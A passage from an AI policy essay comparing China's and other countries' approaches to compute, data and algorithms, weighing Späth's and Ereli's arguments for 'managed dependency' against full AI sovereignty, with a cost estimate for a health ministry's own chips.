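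The planners' purpose is quite different from Washington's. They want the three inputs to serve as a base for using AI throughout the economy, and nothing in the chapter concerns withholding an input from a rival. To meet demand for compute, they support government purchases of computing services and the leasing of computing power, and they want to lower its cost for small and medium-sized companies. For data, they call for high-quality datasets in fields such as energy, transport, manufacturing and health, and for rules on the fair use of training data. For algorithms, they call for more efficient training and inference, which is what a country short of chips needs most. They also call for exploring paths to AGI, which the AI+ guideline never mentions.

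DigiChina's *Forum* points out that the plan is the first since the United States and its partners restricted chip exports. The planners want "self-reliant and controllable" hardware and software. They are more cautious about size, and ask only for a study of whether to build extremely large computing clusters. They list plentiful data, a complete industrial system and many places to apply AI among China's strengths, but not chips.

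Local governments have adopted the formula. The Chongqing Municipal People's Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), a plan for one of China's largest cities, sets a 2030 goal of strong support from compute, algorithms and data. It also targets more than 90% use of AI devices and agents, so the inputs again serve adoption.

### Does a country need its own capacity in all three?

Velasco and colleagues argue that compute, data and algorithms are each necessary and that none is enough alone, so a country that neglects one may remain dependent on systems built and owned elsewhere. The European Commission similarly sees heavy reliance on cloud infrastructure outside the EU as a risk to economic security.

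In *The Great AI Game*, a paper produced in cooperation with Austria's defence ministry, Späth (2026) argues that independence is the wrong goal for almost every country. He defines AI sovereignty as control over every layer of the supply chain, from minerals to models, and thinks that only the United States and China could realistically achieve it. That seems optimistic even for those two. By his own account, the United States relies on Taiwan for advanced chips and on China for rare earths, while China has yet to show that its copy of ASML's most advanced machine fully works.

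Späth argues that the United States and China are in a race where coming second is a serious loss, and that other countries harm themselves by joining it. Most of what these other countries want from AI, including military targeting, logistics and better public services, is possible with open models that trail the frontier by a few months. Späth recommends that they practise "managed dependency", which means deciding "which layer to secure, which to concede, and to whom". A country can bargain where several suppliers compete, as in cloud computing, but has to accept a sole supplier's terms or go without.

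In *The Compute Hierarchy*, Ereli (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and is more specific about where to specialise. Middle powers could build computing clusters for running models rather than training them, adapt models to local languages and laws, package and test chips, or host data centres where energy is cheap. Ereli also warns about the risks of relying on one patron. In the Gulf deals of May 2025, American chips came with security guarantees, investment commitments and political alignment. A government that accepts such a deal gets compute now, but its future supply depends on staying on good terms with Washington.

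Hosting data centres gives a country less control than their size suggests. Saudi Arabia plans 1.8 gigawatts of AI-ready data centres for $18 billion, according to Späth. At Foxconn's price, $18 billion would fill only about 0.4 gigawatts with Nvidia's newest chips, so foreign tenants will presumably own much of the equipment. Even a country that holds a chokepoint has limited control over it. The Netherlands has ASML, but Washington could press the Dutch government to refuse export licences because ASML's machines contain American parts.

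The two sides partly agree. Velasco and colleagues also say that no country needs to build everything itself, and that many can rent compute or share it with neighbours. But they want every country to develop all three inputs together, even if at different speeds, whereas Späth would let a country leave a whole layer to others. Some capacity in each is a sensible minimum for a country that adapts open models, since it needs local examples, people who know how to use them and access to a few machines. But requiring every investment case to cover all three could push a small country into buying chips it can't fully use.

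Other governments can judge what they could lose by using the same tests that Washington can use to choose what to deny. The most important test is excludability, which is whether a supplier can prevent others from using something. An American company can, within minutes, cut off a foreign ministry that uses its model over the internet. A ministry that runs an open model on rented chips could lose the chips but keep the model and move it elsewhere. If it also owns the chips, a new export ban would stop it from adding to or replacing them, but the existing system would keep working.

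Owning enough chips for essential services can be cheap. Suppose 10,000 nurses and doctors each put 50,000 tokens a day through a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token. That takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, which six H100s can supply at 10% of their peak speed. A health ministry that allowed four times as many for busy hours would need 24 chips, which fit in three ordinary AI servers. It could buy those without a national data-centre programme and rent computing power for less urgent work.

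This strategy depends on somebody continuing to publish good models. Späth warns that countries relying on open models could be stranded if developers found a way to prevent distillation, and Chinese companies might also decide to stop releasing their best models openly. Countries would keep the models they had already downloaded, but these would gradually fall behind, and countries would depend much more on having people who could improve them. Späth considers talent the most durable advantage in AI because nobody can copy or stockpile it. Keeping a few dozen good engineers at home may therefore protect a country with little money better than another thousand chips would.
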